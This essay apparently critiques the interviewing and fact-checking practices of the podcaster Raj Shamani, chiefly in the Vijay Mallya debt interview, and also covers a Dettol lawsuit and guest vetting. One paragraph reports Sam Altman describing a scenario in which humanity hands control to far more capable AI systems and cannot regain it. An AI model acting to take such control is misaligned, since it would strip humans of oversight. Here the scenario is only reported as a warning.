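On 5 June 2025 Shamani released an interview with Vijay Mallya, a businessman wanted in India. Mallya took over United Breweries, the group behind Kingfisher beer, in 1983 at age 28. In 2005 he launched Kingfisher Airlines, which became India's largest carrier while losing money. When it stopped flying in October 2012, it owed large debts to banks and wages to its staff. Mallya had personally guaranteed its loans, and in March 2016 he left for the United Kingdom.

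At the time of the interview, Mallya faced Indian charges of fraud and money laundering, which he denies. India had also declared him a fugitive economic offender, which allows the authorities to seize assets unconnected with the original loans. A UK court approved his extradition in 2018, a ruling that did not decide his guilt, but further proceedings kept him in Britain. India's Supreme Court found him guilty of contempt in 2017 for hiding assets and disobeying court orders, and sentenced him to four months in prison in 2022. Most of this history comes from Outlook Business' *What Vijay Mallya Claimed in His Podcast*, which checked ten of his statements against public records and lawyers' views.

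On the comedian Kapil Sharma's Netflix show in July 2025, Shamani said the interview came about after he approached Mallya on the streets of London, according to Firstpost's *Netflix's 'The Great Indian Kapil Show'* (2025). That doesn't establish whether Mallya set any conditions before he agreed to record. He had some power to do so, because Shamani could present the episode as Mallya's first media appearance in nine years.

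The interview lasts 4 hours, 18 minutes and 47 seconds. Mallya wrote on X that it had 20 million YouTube views in four days, and Storyboard18 reported more than 21 million by 10 June. It had passed 26 million by early November, according to *ARE PODCASTS THE NEW NEWS-BREAKERS?* (Bhavika N, 2025). That is about 1% of all views on Shamani's main channel, from one of nearly 600 episodes.

The conversation was roughly chronological and covered the airline's collapse, the loans, the criminal accusations and Mallya's departure from India. Mallya said he had only guaranteed the loans, had offered to settle them, and would return if India assured him of a fair trial. He also apologised to the airline's employees. Asked whether he had any regrets, he complained about other people's conduct instead of examining his own, saying he regretted that the government and media had made him "a zero from a hero"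 (South First, *Vijay Mallya speaks on trial by media, political targeting, and Kingfisher’s downfall*, 2025).

### What Mallya's account left out

Mallya blamed Kingfisher's collapse on bad luck and timing, above all the 2008 financial crisis. The economic commentator Vivek Kaul disputes this in The News Minute's *Vijay Mallya’s 4.3 hour spin job*. India let private airlines fly abroad only if they had been in business for five years and had 20 aircraft, so Kingfisher would have had to wait until 2010. In June 2007 Mallya's group instead bought 26% of the company that ran Air Deccan, a low-cost airline that would reach five years in 2008. Kingfisher began flying to London in September 2008 and stopped expanding abroad a month later.

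Kaul accepts that the timing was partly unlucky and that the five-year rule probably pushed Mallya into the purchase. But Mallya chose to buy a second airline to save about two years, when there were already signs of economic trouble. A business podcast is a good place to ask why he didn't wait.

His most persuasive argument was that the government had recovered Rs 14,100 crore from him for a debt that a debt tribunal had put at Rs 6,203 crore. Official documents support both figures. The tribunal's order is for Rs 6,203.35 crore, and the finance ministry's annual report values the property returned to the banks at Rs 14,131.6 crore.

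But the tribunal also ordered interest at 11.5% a year from June 2013. If nobody had repaid anything, compound interest would have raised the debt to more than Rs 14,100 crore by mid-2021 and about Rs 22,900 crore by the time of the interview. Repayments reduced the debt, so the true balance depends on when the banks received each sum. Recoveries of more than twice the original Rs 6,203 crore therefore do not show that the government took more than twice what he owed.

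The fact-checkers also had trouble establishing how much had been repaid. A UK High Court order from April 2020 put Mallya's remaining debt at about £1.05 billion, which Outlook Business mistakes for the amount India had recovered. The News Minute cites a newspaper report that about Rs 7,000 crore of Rs 18,000 crore was still unpaid in April 2025, which implies repayments of only about Rs 11,000 crore. Kaul suggests that the banks may not have sold all the property they received, and asks the government to clarify. Mallya can therefore reasonably want a full statement from the banks, which he says his lawyers have requested 15 times.

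The clearest gap in the questioning is where the loans went. The Enforcement Directorate, India's financial-crime agency, alleges that the airline diverted at least Rs 3,547 crore of its bank loans. It says most of this went through inflated aircraft-leasing bills, and Rs 45.42 crore paid for a corporate jet that only Mallya used. In the interview Mallya asked, "Did I fund my lifestyle with it?" The jet allegation bears directly on that question, but according to Kaul, Shamani did not go into these details.

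The agency has not proved these allegations, and Mallya might have had a good answer. Viewers would have learned more from hearing it. Asking him would not have required unusual research, since Shamani's team already prepares a long brief for its interviews.

Outlook Business also examined several smaller claims, partly using the work of K Giriprakash, a journalist who wrote a book about Mallya.

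| What Mallya said | What the checks add |
|---|---|
| A court froze the airline's account, so he could not pay staff | Giriprakash writes that the airline owed wages long before it collapsed, and that Mallya could have used his own money |
| The banks rejected four settlement offers | According to Giriprakash, the offers required the banks to give up a large part of the debt, and the "unconditional" ones came after Mallya had left India |
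| Finance minister Pranab Mukherjee told him not to shrink the airline | Outlook Business found no other public record of this, and Mukherjee died in 2020 |
| The State Bank of India was Air Deccan's lender, and Kingfisher never borrowed from it | This may be true of the first loans, but the bank led a rescue in 2010 that included new credit |

Kaul calls the episode "a carefully constructed image management exercise". He thinks Shamani left out the details to keep the story simple, though he can't know this. Shamani may have judged that Mallya would stop talking if pressed, or may not have known enough to press him.

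Shamani's stated purpose would justify a more patient kind of interview. In the Podnews press release, he says he started the show with "one obsession", which was to understand how extraordinary people think. Letting Mallya explain himself for four hours was defensible because it served that purpose well and put on record a detailed account that other people could then check.

But Mallya was also making claims about money, and many viewers probably took them as fact. He wanted them to, and thanked viewers on X because "my true factual story is being heard". Shamani could have kept the conversation friendly and still asked about the interest and the jet. I think Kaul is right about the missing questions, even if Shamani didn't intend to improve Mallya's image.

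Shamani says little early on to keep viewers watching. This may make him less likely to ask such questions, because a question about a tribunal order takes longer to ask than one about regrets.

### The Sam Altman interview

Shamani's interview with Altman, released on 3 November 2026, was closer to the show's usual subject of how a founder built a company. They discussed the early doubts about OpenAI, its spending on computing power after the GPT-4 model, the launch of ChatGPT, and leadership. Altman also said that he misses going to coffee shops anonymously and now has two security guards beside him, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman tells Raj Shamani he misses anonymous coffee shop visits* (2026).

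In the conversation, Altman called India unusually positive about AI and said it had overtaken the United States as ChatGPT's largest market. Shamani's company repeated the claim about market size in its press release without specifying whether it referred to users or revenue. A country can have the most users and still bring in much less money.

Altman described two ways AI could go badly wrong. In the first, people deliberately or accidentally hand control of the future to systems far more capable than they are, and "we can't get it back", as TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him. In the second, one person, company or country gains far too much power. DoNews' *奥尔特曼：未来人类可能无法从 AI 手中夺回控制权* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, reports both risks and describes the second as a monopoly over AI.

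*Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman had already named both risks in September, when he also welcomed the idea of a US federal safety framework. His answer was therefore new to many of Shamani's viewers, but not to people who follow AI.

The obvious follow-up to the second risk is about Altman himself, because he runs one of the companies that could become too powerful. An interviewer could ask who outside OpenAI can overrule him, or what would make him delay a product. No document can settle a prediction about AI the way a tribunal order can settle what Mallya owed. But a specific commitment, unlike a general warning, gives viewers something to hold Altman to later.

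### Umar Punjabi and checking guests beforehand

Altman and Mallya were both well known before they met Shamani. Umar Punjabi, who appeared on the show in 2025, describes himself as a successful foreign-exchange trader. Viewers accused him of involvement in scams and criticised Shamani for giving him a platform. Shamani deleted the episode.

The accusations came from viewers, and deleting the video did not establish whether they were true. Still, a self-described trading millionaire needs more checking than most guests. He has no product to show, as a soap seller does, and he could have paid for an expensive car with money he made elsewhere. Audited accounts or complete brokerage records would be much better evidence. A guest who can't provide them may still be honest, but the show has no good reason to present him as an expert on making money.

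Shamani's team now uses AI to help vet guests. It can quickly find old complaints and court cases, but it won't find losses that a trader has never disclosed. Someone on the team still has to ask for the trader's records and be willing to cancel the interview.

A mistake of this kind could be costly for the followers Shamani once said he wanted to make "financially free". Viewers who copy a currency trader can lose their savings, which is worse than the time they would lose by following bad advice about starting a podcast.

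### The Dettol lawsuit

The dispute over dermatologist Manjot Marwah's episode was about her comments on Dettol, a widely sold antiseptic liquid. The episode, "Skin Mistakes You Didn't Know! Tanning & Sunburn EXPOSED", came out on 1 April 2025. In it she said that no dermatologist would recommend cleaning wounds with Dettol, because it burns the wound and slows healing. She also advised against adding it to bath water and said it was better suited to floors than skin, according to BOOM's *Reckitt Sues Dermatologist, Influencers for ‘False’ Claims About Dettol*.

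Another influencer, Ritik Chaturvedi, shared a clip on Instagram on 5 April with a caption telling people never to use Dettol on their skin. Two days later Dettol's maker, Reckitt Benckiser India, went to the Delhi High Court. It accused Marwah, Shamani and Chaturvedi of making false and defamatory statements, Storyboard18 reported.

Justice Saurabh Banerjee at first declined to issue an interim order and gave the defendants a chance to respond (Verma, 2025, *Dettol Drags Dermatologist Dr Manjot Marwah And Influencers Raj Shamani*). On 8 April Shamani settled and promised the court he would cut the disputed passage (Thapliyal, 2025, *YouTuber Raj Shamani Agrees Before Delhi High Court To Cut Dr Manjot*). He had 24 hours to do it, according to LatestLaws.

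The court issued a consent decree, which gives legal force to terms the parties have agreed between themselves. The judge read the agreement and found its terms lawful, according to SCC Online's *Delhi HC decrees suit between Reckitt Benckiser and social media influencer*. He did not have to decide whether Dettol slows healing, and the court did not find that Marwah's claims were false.

The settlement reveals little about whether Shamani thought his guest was wrong. Fighting a large company in court is expensive, and he could keep the rest of the episode by removing one passage. Marwah had more at stake because the claims were hers and concerned her profession. *Dettol vs. Dermatologist* (Nasim, 2025) reported that Reckitt planned to continue its case against her after settling with Shamani. Storyboard18 later reported, however, that she too had told the court she was willing to remove the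 material.

Shamani could not be expected to know the research on wound care, but he could have asked the doctor what the evidence was, and whether her warning applied to diluted Dettol or only to Dettol straight from the bottle. Her answers would have helped viewers who keep a bottle at home, and might also have made the passage easier to defend.

### Anupam Kher's complaint

In August 2025 the actor Anupam Kher complained that Shamani had cut Kher's advice on humility from their published interview, and he called Shamani "fake". He also said an interviewer should always research his guests. It is unclear whether Shamani restored the missing remarks.

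Long interviews are usually cut, and guests often disagree with the host about what to keep. Cutting for length needs no special justification, but Kher's comment about research suggests that some of his advice may have been meant for Shamani personally. If so, Shamani had an interest in leaving it out, and viewers had more reason to want to hear it.

Only the full recording could show whether the cuts changed Kher's meaning. Shamani could avoid similar disputes by releasing the uncut audio when a guest objects, but some guests speak freely because they expect the recording to be edited.

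### Corrections after release

Shamani cut one passage from the Marwah episode and deleted the Punjabi episode entirely. The Mallya interview was still gaining views five months after its release, despite detailed published criticism. The seriousness of the possible errors does not explain this difference well, since Marwah was giving a professional opinion in her own field, while Mallya was defending himself against criminal charges. A better explanation may be that Reckitt had lawyers and a specific passage it wanted removed, whereas Kaul had only an article.

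Three cases are too few to establish a rule. Leaving the Mallya interview online was probably the right decision, because deleting it would have removed a useful record of what he said. Deleting Punjabi's video also removes a useful record, but it keeps new viewers from acting on advice that may be unsafe. It doesn't help people who have already watched the video unless Shamani also tells them why it is gone.

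If a disputed interview stays up, Shamani could put corrections and links to the main documents in the video's description. For the Mallya episode, these could include the tribunal's order on interest and the allegations about the jet, along with Mallya's denial. Many viewers never open a description, so a short note on screen would work better. The Mallya video gained about five million views between 10 June and early November 2025, so even a late correction can reach a large audience.
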